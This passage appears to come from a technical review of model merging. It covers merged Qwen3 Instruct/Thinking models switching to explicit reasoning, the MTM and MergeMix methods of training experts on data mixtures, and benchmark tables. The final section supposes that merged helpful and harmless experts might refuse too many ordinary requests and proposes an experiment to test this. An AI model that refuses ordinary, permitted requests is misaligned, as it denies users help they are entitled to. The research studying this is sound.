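| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.4% | 70.2% | 6,492 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 100.0% | 85.9% | 1,445 | 99.6% |
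| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9% | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 2,091 | 100.0% |

As λ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the merged model went from almost never reasoning explicitly to almost always doing so. Yet accuracy on AIME'25 rose at every step up to λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.5 it was 62.5%, close to the 63.5% given by linear interpolation between the two original models' scores. Merging can therefore produce an abrupt switch to explicit reasoning without poor performance in between.

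The IFEval results fit the drift account better. Both original models scored above 83%, but the equal merge scored 68.8%, about 16 points below the line between their scores. At λ = 0.4, the merged model's answers were more than three times as long as either original's and nearly always lacked a reasoning block. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to questions that limit the length of the answer. If they are right, the score fell because the merged model wrote overlong answers, not because merging had damaged its weights more generally.

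The two Qwen models may also be unusually easy to merge. By the researchers' measure of distance between weights, they are 0.027 apart, while Instruct is 0.056 from the pretrained model and Thinking is 0.064 from it. The two models probably share much of their training after the pretrained stage. Two experts trained separately from a pretrained model share none of that later training, so models partway between the OLMo experts could perform badly even though there is little sign of this between the Qwen models.

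In a larger pair, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the switch came between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, so it doesn't always happen at equal weights. The result also depends on the base model used to calculate the task vectors. When Wu and colleagues merged the smaller pair with TIES and used the pretrained model as the base, 15.6% of AIME'25 answers contained explicit reasoning. When they used a later Qwen3-4B that supports both modes as the base for the same two experts, 65.4% did.

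Merging only some layers helps to locate the reasoning mode. Mixing 80% of the Thinking model into the last two-thirds of the layers, and leaving the rest as in Instruct, produced explicit reasoning in every AIME'25 answer. Mixing the same share into only the first third produced explicit reasoning in none of them.

### Training experts on mixtures

MTM changes the experts rather than the merging rule, by training each expert on a mix of both objectives. For example, a developer might train the direct expert on 70% direct answers and 30% reasoning, and the reasoning expert on the reverse. The developer then merges the two and can repeat the process from the merged model.

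The full method chooses the proportions automatically. It begins with single-objective experts, merges them at many weights and tests each merge on every objective. The merge with the best overall balance becomes the starting model for the next round. For each objective, the method also picks the merge that does best without too large a drop on the others. The weights of that merge determine the data mixture for the corresponding expert in the next round.

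Turning merge weights into data proportions relies on an approximation. If θ(p) is the model that results from training on data mixture p, then

Σ α_k θ(p_k) ≈ θ(Σ α_k p_k).

Merging experts with weights α_k should give roughly the same model as training once on their data, mixed in the same proportions. For example, giving a 70/30 expert three times the weight of a 30/70 expert corresponds to training one model on a 60/40 mixture.

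Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why this can work. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, g_k the gradient of objective k there, and H_k its curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Let t be the learning rate times the number of training steps. Training on all the data together, in proportions α_k, then gives approximately

θ₀ − tΣ_k α_k g_k + (t²/2) Σ_k Σ_j α_k α_j H_k g_j,

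while merging single-objective experts gives approximately

θ₀ − tΣ_k α_k g_k + (t²/2) Σ_k α_k H_k g_k.

The two agree except in the last term, which is small if training is short. Wang and colleagues therefore start all the experts from the same model, train them only briefly and keep the learning rate constant. In a test with maths and code, the merged models' scores followed the same trends as those of models trained on mixed data, but there was a consistent gap between the two sets of scores. Merging may therefore be better at predicting which mixture will work best than how well that mixture will work.

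The last term also suggests that a merge of single-objective experts lacks the cross terms, such as H₁g₂, that joint training includes. These terms reflect how learning one objective changes what the model still has to learn for the other. They are missing from the merge because neither expert trained on the other's data. An equal merge of experts trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures has cross terms 84% as large as those of an equal joint mixture (0.7 × 0.3 against 0.5 × 0.5).

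Without the last term, an equal merge would be the same whether the experts were trained on single objectives or on 70/30 mixtures, so in this approximation the whole benefit of mixed training comes from interactions between the objectives. The mixed experts are also only about 40% as far apart as the single-objective experts, which fits the drift account, but being closer together doesn't by itself move their midpoint.

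By the same approximation, however, averaging the two mixed experts can only imitate data mixtures between 70/30 and 30/70. A developer who wanted a stronger preference for either behaviour would need different experts.

### How well the remedy works

MTM's developers tested it on two problems. In the first, they combined skills in maths, coding and instruction following. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B and on MBPP+, a programming test, for OLMo-7B.

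| Model | Qwen3-4B: MATH-500 | OLMo-7B: MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Maths expert | 84.4% | 54.3% |
| Code expert | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Instruction-following expert | 76.4% | 63.7% |
| Linear merge | 83.1% | 64.6% |
| TIES | 83.1% | 63.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 81.7% | 59.3% |
| One model trained on a MergeMix mixture | 80.4% | 62.2% |
| MTM, one round | 82.5% | 62.4% |
| MTM, several rounds | 82.4% | 64.6% |

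MTM with several rounds had the highest average score across five tests on both base models. Its advantage over the MergeMix mixture was largest in following instructions. The linear merge of single-objective experts also did well on MATH-500, coming within 1.3 points of the maths expert and slightly ahead of MTM. The developers chose the merge's weights by grid search, which needs to find only one good mixture of the experts, even if many are poor.

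The gains were also uneven when the developers reused the Qwen3-4B recipe on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Average accuracy was higher than for an equal merge of single-objective experts (37.5% vs. 34.1%), but accuracy on MATH-500 was lower (32.0% vs. 37.0%).

The second problem was merging direct and reasoning modes on OLMo-7B. A search over merge weights can't solve it, because the search can find a model that reasons or one that answers directly, but the developer needs one model that does both. The MTM merge kept the modes separate and gave short answers when prompted for them, as did a single model trained on both kinds of data without merging. MTM was at least as accurate as that model in reasoning mode and used fewer tokens in direct mode.

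### Learning when to use each mode

The unmerged model's success suggests a simpler explanation than drift. The direct expert was trained only on direct answers and the reasoning expert only on answers with reasoning, so neither had to learn that the right mode depends on the request. Averaging the two has no obvious way to produce that rule, even if the models interpolated between them perform well. Mixed data pair each kind of request with its own kind of answer, so they can teach the rule along with the behaviours.

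*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a merge that fits this explanation. The experts for maths, code and following instructions all started from a model trained on a mixture of the three. The maths expert used an average of 14,850 tokens on maths problems, but only 490 on programming and 280 on instructions. Merging the experts with equal weights, using task arithmetic, produced a model that averaged 11,240, 560 and 410 tokens on the same tasks. The merged model still reasoned at length on maths, but not on the other tasks.

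Here the maths expert already gave long answers only for maths, so the merge didn't have to create that distinction. But a shared, mixed starting point may also make the experts' weights more compatible, so this example fits both explanations. A better test would be to train single-mode experts with a penalty on the distance between their weights. If the weights stayed close but the merged model still ignored the requested mode, drift could not be the main cause.

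A harmless expert trained only on harmful prompts could have the same problem, because refusing is always right in its data. A helpful expert trained only on ordinary requests never learns when to refuse. The merged model might then refuse too much or too little, depending on λ. Giving each expert some of the other's prompts might help. This is an inference from the experiments on modes, and none of the studies cited here has tested it.

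Some earlier results are consistent with it. Tanwar and Atanasova's jointly trained reward models distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones much better than those trained only on harmlessness data. Rewarded soups produced smooth fronts when both experts trained on prompts from the same task. RESM also avoided collapsing into refusing or answering everything, but its experts came from chat models that already had safety training.

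The parallel is limited because the OLMo experts started from a pretrained model, whereas a chat model may already be able to tell when to refuse, and a harmless expert trained from it can retain some of that ability. The refusal expert that Choudhary and colleagues trained still answered most benign prompts, and so did its linear merge with the grading expert. However, a user can ask for a mode explicitly, while a model has to identify a harmful request from its content. That distinction is probably harder to learn, and 30% of ordinary prompts may not be enough to teach it.

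The training method could also matter. MTM's developers used only supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to future work. Under PPO, each expert learns from its own responses, so two experts can end up training on very different text even if they start with the same prompts. Fixing the proportions of prompts would then give a developer less control over what each expert learns.

Researchers could directly test the parallel with short-answer and long-reasoning modes by training two harmless experts from one pretrained model on the same number of examples, one on harmful prompts only and the other on 70% harmful and 30% ordinary prompts. They would train two helpful experts in the matching way, merge each pair at many values of λ, and measure how often the merged models refuse harmful and ordinary requests. The parallel would hold if the pair trained on mixed prompts refused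 just as many harmful requests and far fewer ordinary ones.
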